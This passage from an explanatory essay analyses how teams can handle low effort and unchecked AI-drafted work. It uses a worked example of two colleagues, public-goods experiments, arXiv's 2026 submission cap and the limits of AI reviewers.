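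A team could reduce this problem by asking every member what they checked, whether or not they used AI. If Lee writes that he compared all the figures with the accounts but didn't open the sources, Noor knows to spend her hour on the sources. This is more useful to her than a label saying whether he used AI, since a colleague may have used AI for every page and read each one twice. But Lee can still lie about what he checked, and a chatbot can produce a detailed list of checks in seconds.

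### Sending the checking back to the writer

Lee will check his half if passing it on unchecked gives him more trouble than checking it. In the earlier example with hidden faults, his half stayed at 50 points because he had no reason to spend an hour marking the errors in his AI draft. A rule that lets Noor return any draft its writer hasn't checked gives him a reason if he wants to be finished by Friday. Once he has marked the errors, she can repair the half to 80 points.

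The right to return work is useful only if Noor is willing to use it. At eleven on the night before the deadline, she will probably fix the draft herself, and Lee knows that. If each half is due earlier, Lee can believe she would return his, because he would still have time to do the work.

Noor also needs a quick way to tell whether Lee has checked anything. Suppose his half has 40 references and ten of them don't support his claims. If she opens five at random, she has a 78% chance of finding at least one bad reference, and she can then return the whole draft without looking for the others. If only one of the 40 is bad, the chance is 12.5%. A spot check is roughly what she needs to decide whether to send the draft back, because it usually catches a careless draft, though it will miss most isolated errors.

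AI makes this rule easier to get around. A returned draft used to mean another evening of work for Lee, but now he can prompt a new one in five minutes. If each new draft also has ten bad references, he has a better than even chance of getting a draft past her within three tries, and she has to do a spot check each time. A team that returns unchecked work also needs to limit how often people can resubmit it.

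Limits on volume have worked less clearly where anyone can join. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported in November that they rose again in October, to 42,152, a record at the time.

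Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, so it might still have prevented an even larger rise. But it only limits how many papers each person can submit, so the total can still grow as more people submit. It also doesn't affect someone who used to post one paper a year and now posts one a month, and co-authors can stay under it by taking turns as the submitter.

A small team doesn't have this problem, because no new members appear when Noor tells Lee to send one version of his half instead of three. The limit also makes Lee pick the best version himself instead of leaving that to Noor, and he can't choose sensibly without reading them. Open-source projects are in between, which is why some use GitHub's controls to restrict who may send code.

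Another way to make writers bear the consequences is to name one person who must answer for each part. This helps with Holmström's problem that a shared result doesn't show who fell short. If Lee is responsible for the accounts and a client finds an error in them, Lee has to explain it, even if a model wrote the page. That gives him a reason to read the page before the client does.

Putting a member's name on a section helps only if somebody outside the pair asks that member about it. If the client always calls Noor, having Lee's name on page six makes no difference to Lee. Dividing responsibility can also leave nobody responsible for checking that the parts agree. Unless the team assigns that job, the member with the highest quality target will probably take it on.

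### Choosing partners, and who is left over

Noor could do without most of these rules if she worked with someone like herself. In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments* (Page, Putterman and Unel, 2005), players could say whom they wanted in their group. Contributions rose, and the groups that formed first contributed the most. Letting players choose partners rewards generosity, because those who give more can expect better partners.

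Two people like Noor and two like Lee can write two reports in mixed pairs, or in pairs who want the same quality and share the work equally. The table compares the two arrangements to show who gains, using the numbers from the first version of Noor and Lee's report, without AI.

| | Each pair has one of each | Like works with like |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the two reports | 80 and 80 | 80 and 40 |
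| Minutes each person like Noor gains, after subtracting her work | 400 | 800 |
| Minutes each person like Lee gains, after subtracting his work | 800 | 300 |

Sorting is much fairer to people like Noor, who now do half the work on their report instead of all of it. But people like Lee lose more than people like Noor gain, and one client gets a report worth only 40 points. A manager who cares about both reports may therefore prefer to keep mixed pairs and pay Noor for the extra work. Free AI drafts worth 50 points would reduce the harm from sorting, since the weaker report would then be worth 50 points without any work from that pair.

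The people left over may contribute much less. Without rules, groups of low contributors in Eriksson and Strimling's experiment gave about a third as much as groups of high contributors. The low contributors were the lowest-giving third of ordinary student volunteers, not unusually selfish people. Some might have given more alongside people who gave more, since many low contributors are conditional cooperators who expect little from others.

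In experiments by Ones and Putterman (2004), groups did significantly better overall when less cooperative people joined people inclined to punish free-riding. The arrangement also excluded people who retaliated against cooperators. For an office, this suggests pairing Lee with a colleague who will send his draft back, rather than one who quietly fixes it or doesn't care. That colleague may find the job thankless, and would spend more time enforcing standards than Noor would with a partner like herself.

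People can choose suitable partners only if they know something about each other. Someone new to a firm has no track record there, and colleagues may mistake a slow writer for one who doesn't care.

### When an AI reviewer helps

An AI reviewer can make other rules easier to apply by cutting the time that checks take. How much it helps depends on how quickly a person can confirm the faults it lists. In the earlier example, Lee's half stands at 50 points and takes Noor three hours to check herself. Each ten-point repair gains her half an hour, so repairing 20 points' worth of faults found by an AI reviewer gains her an hour. She should therefore use the reviewer's list if she can go through it in less than an hour, and the half then ends at 70 points instead of 50.

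If the AI reviewer's list is full of false alarms, checking it might take her 80 minutes, and she is better off ignoring it. She can check in a minute whether a source exists, but she may have to reread the whole section to judge a warning that its argument is unconvincing. AI reviewers will therefore probably help teams more with figures and references than with whether the report makes sense.

Noor can test a warning by looking at the passage, but testing an approval requires the full check she hoped to avoid. Suppose 30% of her colleagues' sections have a serious error, and an AI reviewer flags 60% of those sections and no others. About 15% of the sections it approves are still wrong. If a check takes 12 minutes, she should keep checking approved sections, because their 85% chance of being right is below the 90% that justified trust in the earlier example.

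If the reviewer is the same model that wrote the sections, it may miss the same errors and catch only 20% of the wrong sections. Then about 26% of approved sections are wrong, compared with 30% before the review. The approval gives her almost no information. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment stopped reading when their program was usually right, and she may do the same when she sees a green tick, leaving nobody to check the AI's review.

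An AI reviewer is probably most useful before Lee sends his half. He knows what the draft was supposed to do, so he can deal with its warnings faster than Noor can. She can then run a different model on the revised draft. But Lee has little reason to act on the warnings unless Noor can send the draft back.

### Agreeing on the work before anyone starts

Colleagues could also agree on how good the report should be before anyone drafts it, as some of the Microsoft employees wanted. *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations* (Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval, 2015) tested something similar with a public goods game. Players could chat at intervals about what each should give, and could also transfer money to each other. In some groups, members who had done better in an earlier task received higher returns from the public good.

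Sixteen of the 17 mixed groups reached a stable agreement, although it wasn't binding. But only four got every member to contribute everything, whereas all of the uniform groups did. Most of the other mixed groups chose more equal earnings or a compromise. Talking raised cooperation in mixed groups only 38% as much as it did in uniform groups.

Members who benefited more could have solved this by paying the others to contribute fully, but players mostly spread their transfers equally, regardless of the returns each person received. Those who benefited more may have felt they had earned their advantage. Noor might be just as reluctant to do an hour of Lee's other work in return for something she thinks he should have done anyway.

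These agreements were about tokens, which everyone could count, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well people can agree on the quality of a report. It does show that people with different interests can make and keep promises, and that they are likely to settle for less than the group could achieve.

Splitting the difference on quality would be a mistake for Noor and Lee. In the version without AI, they might agree on 60 points, halfway between their targets, and write 30 each. Noor would be 675 minutes better off than with no report, and Lee 375. If Lee still writes 30 points but Noor writes 50, the report reaches 80, and those gains rise to 700 minutes for her and 500 for him, although he does no more work. Both prefer the better report, so they need to settle how much of it Lee will write.

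That agreement has to describe work that Noor can verify. Agreeing that Lee will "write a good half" doesn't help, because she can't check it. If they agree that Lee will open every source, confirm that it supports the claim, and send his half by Wednesday, Noor can spot-check his work and still have time to return it. Lee may still refuse, since he would gain 800 minutes if she did everything. He has a reason to agree only if she can credibly say she will stop working with him, reciprocate in some way, or ask a manager to decide.

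Each of these rules addresses a different cause of low effort or poor quality, so a team needs to know which cause it faces before choosing a rule.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and fines between colleagues | Free-riding that colleagues can see | AI output hides the effort, or members retaliate over what is fair |
| Inspections with fixed penalties | Free-riding that colleagues can't see | Checks take too long, or members vote for weak penalties |
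| Saying what one used and checked | Readers don't know where to look for faults | Honest people lose trust and others lie |
| Returning unchecked work | Writers leave the checking to readers | The deadline is too close, or a new draft takes minutes |
| Naming a person for each part | The shared result doesn't show who fell short | Nobody outside the team asks that person about errors |
| Limits on volume | Readers receive more than they can check | New senders replace the ones the limit stops |
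| Choosing partners | Members have different quality targets | The people left over produce poor work together |
| AI reviewers | Checking takes too long | People trust approvals without reading the work |
| Agreeing on each member's work in advance | Members have different ideas of a fair share | The member who wants less gains more by refusing |
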